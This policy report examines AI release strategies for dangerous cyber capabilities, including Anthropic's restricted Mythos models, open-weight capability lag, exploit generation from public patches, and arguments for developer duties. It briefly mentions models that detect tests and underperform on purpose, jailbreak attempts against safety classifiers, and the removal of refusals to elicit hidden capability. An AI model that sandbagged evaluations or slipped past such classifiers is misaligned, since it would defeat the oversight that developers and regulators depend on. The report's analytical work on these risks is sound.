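The yellow zone includes options between an API and a public download. A developer can give the weights only to approved researchers, or publish some layers of the network and keep the rest on its own servers. Splitting the model this way slows it down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers if the hidden part is small.

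Concordia AI and Z.ai present GLM-5.3 as a practical example of staged release, though Z.ai is not a neutral judge of its own model. Vetted partners could test the model during a delay of about two weeks, but once Z.ai published the weights, anyone could exploit the model's safety gap.

### What tests can miss

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training sets and simple tools, and they did not pretrain gpt-oss further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Someone with better tools might get more capability from the same weights a year later.

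Concordia AI and Z.ai propose testing a model again whenever the training methods, the tools or the form of release change materially. This works reasonably well for a model behind an API, because the developer can add safeguards if a new test goes badly. A developer that plans to publish the weights won't be able to add them after release, so it needs a wider margin of safety.

Even extensive tests may not give a developer a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. It released the model anyway, but through its own service, where it could still add filters or withdraw access.

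Another objection is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such a model might refuse more often during a test than afterwards, or perform below its real ability. Worst-case testing reduces both problems. The testers have already removed the refusals, and further training rewards success, so a model that underperforms on purpose should gradually stop. This training helps only with the skills the testers choose to target.

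The developer also chooses the tests, the comparison models and the pass mark for its own model, and it usually earns money if the model passes. In the gpt-oss study, the altered model scored level with o3 on SecureBio's tests but mostly below it on OpenAI's own. The difference didn't change the release decision, but it shows why outside tests are worth having. Outsiders can do a proper worst-case test only if the developer gives them the weights or a version without safeguards. How much governments can demand before release depends on the country.

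### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human, which Anthropic attributed to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic could not easily have sold the model without its hacking ability. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, wrote that the software industry needed time to prepare (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

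Anthropic gave access to a group of defenders instead. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. They could search their own systems and open-source programs for flaws, but Anthropic kept the model's weights.

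Before the launch, the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

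The figure of 10,000 comes from Anthropic and its partners and covers all flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. Anthropic gave more detail about a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage of the open-source search, by 22 May | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, mostly at six independent security firms | 1,752 |
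| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, but maintainers had repaired only one in seven of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that many reports were recent and that some repairs go unannounced. It also acknowledges that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded, and that some had asked it to slow down.

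Serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organisations that concluded attackers using AI would probably overwhelm many organisations in the near term. Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but how much they benefit depends on how quickly they can repair software and install the updates.

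The strongest model may not be what defenders need most. Businesses using Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that the businesses were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

In June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that they came from 15 countries and from industries including power, healthcare and communications, and that Anthropic declined to name them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements. Each additional organisation can repair more software, but also gives intruders another possible way to reach the model. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted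 Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions an investigation into reported unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic began offering one underlying model in two forms. Any customer could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are separate AI systems, to check for dangerous requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity or most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt at distillation, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Mythos 5 does not have the cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned to let a small number of biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones.

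This arrangement depends on Anthropic keeping the weights, because Fable 5 contains the same capabilities as Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. In a separate programme that paid outsiders for finding weaknesses, participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people using them. To help with this, it keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who might prefer that it keep none.

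The broad restrictions also affect legitimate work. Anthropic reports that over 95% of sessions never switch to Opus 4.8, but that figure includes everyone who uses Fable 5 to write software or summarise documents. A biologist would run into the restriction constantly. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged that some legitimate security work would be diverted too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A wrongly diverted user still gets an answer from a capable model, which is better than a refusal but may not be enough for difficult work.

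### OpenAI's models for vetted defenders

OpenAI gave more people access to its security models from the start. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports that in April 2026 the company opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work, to thousands of developers. In May, it offered the stronger GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source told Axios that this model was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026).

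Both belong to a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which OpenAI checks who users are and relaxes its filters more for those it trusts more. The Decoder writes that approved researchers can use GPT-5.5-Cyber to analyse malware and carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses). OpenAI still blocks requests that could cause real-world harm. Comparisons with Mythos rest on test scores, which measure what defenders could do with the model, not how many flaws they have repaired with it.

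### Defenders who are left out

When developers restrict access to a model, they decide whose security matters most. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Large technology companies and banks can easily make their case for access, but a town's water company, which faces the same attackers, may not know whom to ask.

Small organisations benefit when larger ones repair software that everybody uses. If Mozilla fixes Firefox, a school that installs the update is safer even without access to Mythos. But these repairs don't fix the school's own website or a badly configured network.

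Anthropic has since tried to reach more defenders without giving them unrestricted use of the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) announced that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but can't instruct the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

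Defenders investigating a break-in need to use a model directly, so a scan of this kind would not have helped Hugging Face in July, when closed models refused to assist its investigation. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now offers security professionals three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Customers on any paid plan, including individuals, can apply. A small team that has already passed the checks can start work as soon as it discovers an attack, but one that has never applied would face the same refusals as Hugging Face.

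## How long a capability stays with its first developer

Anthropic gave defenders an advantage by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, but that advantage could last only until someone published the weights of a comparable model. The capability lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed-weight model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Recent estimates range from about two to ten months, depending on the models and tests.

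### Measuring the lag

Researchers take an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and find the first closed model that scored at least as well. They then count the time between the two releases:

lag = date the open weights came out − date a closed model first reached that score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to the Progress Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts older and newer models on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no stronger open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so an estimate made just after a major release will be lower than one made just before the next.

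Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. In *Prediction*, Dborin used another Artificial Analysis index to forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026. On that day, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

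### What can distort the figure

The choice of tests can completely change the estimate of how long a capability stays with its first developer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with several closed models. CAISI had switched off the closed models' request filters to measure their full capability.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
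|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS AIME, public) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond, public) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Developing exploits for browser flaws (ExploitBench, public) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

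The mathematics test is too easy to separate these models, so judged by that test alone, GLM-5.2 would have almost no lag. On PortBench, an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the best closed models. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly less capable on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or because copies are on the web, which raises a model's scores more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and puts open models' lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, though outsiders can't check them as easily.

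Another source of error is weak elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking ability by how long the same tasks would take a person. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased the length of the tasks it could manage from about 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. If testers give an open model a smaller budget or worse tools than its closed rival, they will overestimate the lag.

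Counting unreleased models could make the measured lag longer. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For example, Amazon Ergo's lag is measured from the June release of Claude Fable 5. If Mythos Preview was already that capable when Anthropic announced it in April, including it would add nine weeks. A study of how fast developers catch up should start from the first model with the capability, even a secret one, but the time is useful to defenders only once they get access.

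### The lag in hacking ability

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models most likely to be the best at hacking when they came out.

The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, and eight required the knowledge of someone with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months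 older.

The second part used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier.

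From these results AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose lag on the simulated network was at least seven months. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it had fewer networks to test on. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

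The open models were much cheaper at the developers' advertised prices. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which partly makes up for its lower success rate.

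CAISI reached a similar figure for hacking by combining the results of many tests into one scale. On this scale, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which is four months older. Its overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

Other open models are close to the frontier in general but well behind on a dangerous capability. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's general measure, but it scored 32.2% on the British and American exploit test, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A general lag is therefore a poor guide to when a particular dangerous capability will spread.

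Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has published several estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, listed by date in *Open-weight models*. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives the average lag in general ability since January 2026. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

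| Published | Source | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Edwards and Emberson | General | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
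| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 2 months at release, 3 months a month later |

The lag in hacking appears to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, according to AISI's figures, while Epoch AI's average for the general lag grew slightly. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro in December, AISI wrote that the gap "has broadly held". Even if the lag is stable, the models anyone can download keep getting more dangerous as the frontier advances. Martin reports a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

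### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Mythos Preview is the clearest case for measuring how long a restriction delayed the spread of a capability, because Anthropic announced the capability and the restriction on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected defenders | 0 |
| 22 May | Anthropic reports that its partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws | 45 |
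| 16 June | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| 14 August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | 129 |
| Late August to early September | GLM-5.3's weights become public | About 143 to 150 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 211 |

Nearly five months passed between Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's public weights. That was also the capability lag only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. It came close in Anthropic's test on known browser flaws, but Lee and Barry's estimate of six to seven months is harder to interpret because its starting point is unclear. Counting back from GLM-5.3's August release gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, while counting back from their own article gives March or April.

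Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an upper limit on the delay, because it matched Claude Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on AISI's simulated networks. Defenders therefore had between five and seven months before an open-weight model reached the level that had worried Anthropic in April.

### What the time is worth

Defenders can use those months to prepare, and AISI calls the lag "a preparation time". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) argues that as more organisations learn to build a capability, it becomes harder to keep it from everyone who would misuse it. The paper therefore calls for society to also reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage. Against hacking, defence includes repairing software, and remedies include keeping backups so that a hospital can restore its records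 after an attack.

The protection this provides depends on several steps all succeeding. If defenders find 80% of the flaws that attackers could exploit with the new model, maintainers repair 70% of those, and users install 90% of the repairs in time, then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about half, of the exploitable flaws are fixed on users' systems when the open-weight model arrives. A model that is better at finding flaws mostly raises the first number. In Anthropic's search of open-source projects, maintainers had repaired only 14% of the flaws reported to them by late May. At that repair rate, only about a tenth of the exploitable flaws would be fixed in time.

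Mozilla used the time well, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits both more capable models and Mozilla's much better methods of directing them and filtering out false reports. An organisation without engineers to do that work would have gained less from the same access.

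The time also does little to help defenders who can't use the restricted model. A week after GLM-5.2 came out, Saxe wrote in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers now had a capable model they could run in private, while most defenders had no access to Mythos. Saxe wanted security teams and their suppliers to have the best models, even if some attackers then gained access too. This would give up only part of the restriction's benefit, because Anthropic would still hold the weights and could watch for misuse.

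A head start helps less against biological weapons than against hacking, and its length may differ too. AISI measured only hacking and warns against applying its figures to other capabilities. CAISI's results suggest the lag in scientific knowledge may be short. GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 on graduate-level science questions. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested.

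### When a repair helps the attacker

Repairing a software flaw can reveal it. When Mozilla publishes a change to Firefox's source code, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. Users remain exposed during the patch gap, the time until the repaired version reaches their computers. Few attackers used to benefit from this gap, because turning a repair into an exploit took a skilled person a long time.

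Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, on its own, built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox patches. The model also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public.

By the autumn GLM-5.3 could do something similar. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment modelled on an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to produce a working exploit. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. A user who merely opened the attacker's web page would have lost a file from their computer. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

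Each successful attack used about $1,000 of computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. The newest versions also required a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Neither Z.ai nor any other company hosting the model blocked the work, which the researchers had described as a security exercise.

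Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than a week. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and publishing them separately if an attacker could combine the flaws. Adapting to models like GLM-5.3 therefore requires permanently faster updates as well as a one-time search for old flaws.

### The warnings and what happened

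When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it warned that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. Three days later the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview.

Nathan Lambert quotes both warnings in his article of 30 October, which revisits an argument he had made a few weeks earlier. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was the open model that crossed the threshold everyone feared, and that little had visibly changed more than a month after its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He thought attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. In his view, events were disproving the prediction that current open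 models would cause unprecedented damage.

A quiet September could mean that the warnings were exaggerated, or that the delay worked, since defenders had spent nearly five months using Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. It is weak evidence of what would have happened in April, when Firefox still contained hundreds of flaws that Mozilla has since fixed. A month is also a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool and for victims to discover and report attacks.

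Many critical flaws were then disclosed in quick succession in widely used software, including the code-hosting system GitLab. Some in the industry called this "Black October". Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" had been too vague, and that some people in AI safety had reasonably predicted a period of instability. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software. He still considered this different from public infrastructure going down, which he had not seen.

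A disclosed flaw is also different from an attack. Defenders with better tools will report more flaws even if attackers do nothing, and Lambert took the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working. Finding an exploit is only one step in an attack, and in the Firefox case an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page.

Reports of actual attacks rose as well. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks began in September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is more than seven times the spring's daily rate, and many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical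 infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported. The evidence now fits an acceleration in attacks better than it fits either "little has changed" or the disaster Wiblin described.

### Tracing an attack to a model

The rise began just after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so open models are a plausible cause, but the timing doesn't establish that they caused it. British officials found that attackers were also using resold access to closed models, and attackers had better software for directing AI agents whichever model they used.

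Investigators usually have the attacker's malware, commands and network traffic. These may suggest that an AI agent did the work, since agents act faster than people and try many things at once. They may not show which model was used, because different models can produce much the same exploit. Saxe argues that hosting companies' records had discouraged attackers from relying on closed models, and that GLM-5.2 removed this risk of exposure for anyone who can run eight high-end GPUs in a warehouse.

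Anthropic can report how many accounts it banned for hacking, but Z.ai can't do the same for downloaded copies of GLM-5.3. Counts of known cases will therefore overstate the share of attacks that use closed models.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by measuring how soon attacks begin after a fix is published. A sharp fall in that time would show that attackers had become faster, even if nobody knew which models they used. It would not show how much of the change came from published weights, which a government would need to know before restricting them.

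## Why place duties on developers: the argument and its weak points

If investigators can't tell which model helped an attacker, the threat of punishment does little to make its supplier careful. Many researchers and some lawmakers therefore want legal duties that apply before a model leaves its developer, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities, letting outsiders check the results, and holding back the weights if the results are bad. Their argument runs roughly like this:

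1. Few organisations can train a model with a new dangerous capability, but a great many can hold or use one once it exists.
2. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.
3. The developer knows more about the model than anyone downstream and has better means of changing it.
4. If the developer fixes a problem before release, every later copy has the fix. Otherwise each holder has to fix it separately.
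5. Governments should therefore place duties on developers before release, and not rely only on rules for the people who deploy or use models.

### The proliferation problem

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known statement of this argument. Its 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It covers "frontier" models, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

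Anderljung and colleagues expected regulators to have trouble with such models for three reasons. First, new abilities can appear suddenly as models grow, and users discover others after release. Second, people keep finding ways around safeguards. Third, capabilities spread quickly to people whom regulators can't reach, which the paper called the proliferation problem. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but far less to run, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one.

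In some of the examples Anderljung and colleagues give, capabilities spread very quickly. NVIDIA published StyleGAN, a program that generates realistic faces, in February 2019, and investigators found its faces on fake social media accounts later that year. DeepMind had a language model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. Researchers took two years to reproduce AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Anderljung and colleagues point out that some of these cases were harmless or even beneficial, so they are evidence of how fast capabilities spread, not of how much damage follows.

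Many laws and proposals at the time regulated AI according to where people used it, for example in policing or critical infrastructure. A criminal with a copy of a model doesn't belong to any regulated industry, so Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier developers, make them register and report what they were building, and enforce the standards, possibly by licensing. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary from GovAI, the research institute where several of them worked, calls preventing the spread of frontier models "essential for safety, but difficult to achieve". Anderljung and colleagues also recommended rules for deployment and the period afterwards.

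### The dispute over the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers were already debating developers' duties, though mostly with different risks in mind. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed an AI Act whose strictest requirements applied to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose model has no predetermined use, so most of these requirements would not have applied to its developer. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, later proposed some duties for such developers, but it would have exempted any whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless the developer had reason to expect misuse.

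In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), Gebru, Hanna and colleagues objected to letting developers avoid responsibility with a disclaimer. They argued that a company building a recruitment tool on somebody else's model usually can't examine the training data, so a disclaimer would make it responsible for flaws it couldn't find. More than 50 people and organisations signed the paper, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*. The paper is mainly about bias, hate speech and leaks of personal information, not weapons, so the case for developer duties doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

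Negotiators were making progress on such duties until 9 November 2023. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy suddenly opposed the plans at a Council meeting, under pressure from their own AI companies. The European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. In a joint paper, the three governments insisted that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" (Inquirer, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation*, 2023). They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, initially without sanctions (Euractiv, *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

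They only partly succeeded. The final Act, adopted in 2024, regulates developers of general-purpose models as well as companies that use AI for high-risk purposes. Teichmann describes this as a shift from earlier drafts.

### How well the premises hold

A developer can withdraw API access but cannot recall published weights, so the timing of a duty matters most when a developer plans to publish. Teichmann argues that responsibility should depend partly on control, and that the Act places lighter duties on developers of open models because they no longer control how people use them. But if giving up control always reduced responsibility, a developer could avoid its duties by publishing. The developer still has full control when it decides to publish, so it makes sense to attach duties to that decision.

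Experts mostly agree that developers can reduce risks before release. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures that large developers could take against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 86% said the same about risk assessments. Agreement was at least as high, at 70% to 91%, for sharing information about incidents and security threats, much of which happens after release. The survey did not cover measures by deployers, so its results can't show that developers are better placed than deployers to reduce these risks. Only about 8% of the experts worked in industry.

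A government could also wait and tax developers for any harm their models cause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that these taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't observe what each one believes. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is harmless expects to pay almost nothing, so the tax won't discourage it from releasing the model. Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that the regulator first decide whether a model needs a limited trial, then use the results to allow its release or withdraw it. The trial would have to keep the weights from testers, or the regulator couldn't withdraw the model afterwards.

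The weakest of the four premises is that one fix reaches every copy, because it holds only if the fix lasts. Trained refusals usually don't last, and a well-funded group can undo even data filtering by modifying the model. A decision not to publish the weights affects everyone who might have obtained them, whatever they would have done with them, so a duty to test a model and act on the results is easier to defend than a duty to install any particular safeguard.

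### Three hundred holders and ten developers

Suppose 300 organisations hold copies of a dangerous model. Each has a 1% chance of failing to control its copy, perhaps because a thief takes it or an employee misuses it, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one organisation fails is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95%.

If 300 careful holders of a model each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 95%. To bring that down to 5%, each would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 5,800. If a single developer keeps the only copy and has the same 1% chance of failing, the overall risk is 1%. This is a strong reason to act before the model reaches 300 holders.

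But several developers may be able to build the same capability. If ten can, and each independently has a 20% chance of declining to take precautions, the chance that at least one declines is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%.

If that developer publishes its weights, the other nine developers' precautions don't protect anyone from the published model. A rule that covered all ten and cut each one's chance of declining from 20% to 1% would lower the chance that at least one declined to about 10%. The rule would have to cover more companies over time, because training gets cheaper. With 25 capable developers, each with the original 20% chance of declining, at least one would decline more than 99% of the time.

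These figures are only illustrative. Real failures are rarely independent, since 300 organisations may rely on the same security software. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, a 1% chance of failure is much too low for someone who downloads a model in order to misuse it.

### When a rule for one company changes what another does

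The calculations so far assume that each party's level of care is fixed, but a company may do less about safety if the law makes another company do more. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this with a game-theoretic model, which specifies the players, their choices and their payoffs.

A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for one market, such as medicine. A regulator sets the rules but has no payoff of its own. The game proceeds in five steps:

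1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for the developer, the specialist, both or neither.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer chooses a safety level, s₀, and pays for it.
4. The specialist raises safety to its final level, s₁, and pays for the increase.
5. The product earns revenue, which the companies share.

Either company can also walk away, in which case both get nothing.

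In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the companies invest in. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, and each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so further improvements become steadily more expensive. If the developer receives a share d of the revenue, the payoffs are

developer: d·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²

specialist: (1 − d)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

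where r is the revenue from one unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company.

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, and the companies split revenue evenly. The specialist moves last, so we solve for its choice first. An extra unit of safety earns it 0.5, and adding more costs 2(s₁ − s₀) per unit, so it stops after adding 0.25. It adds the same amount wherever the developer stopped. The developer predicts this and, by the same calculation, also adds 0.25. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company's payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

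Suppose the regulator then requires the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly less than the product had reached without any rule. The developer can now invest nothing, knowing that the specialist must still bring the product up to 0.49. This saves the developer 0.0625 in costs and loses it only 0.005 in revenue, so its payoff rises to 0.245. The specialist also earns 0.245 but spends 0.49², or about 0.240, which leaves a small profit that is still better than walking away. The rule therefore lowers safety from 0.5 to 0.49.

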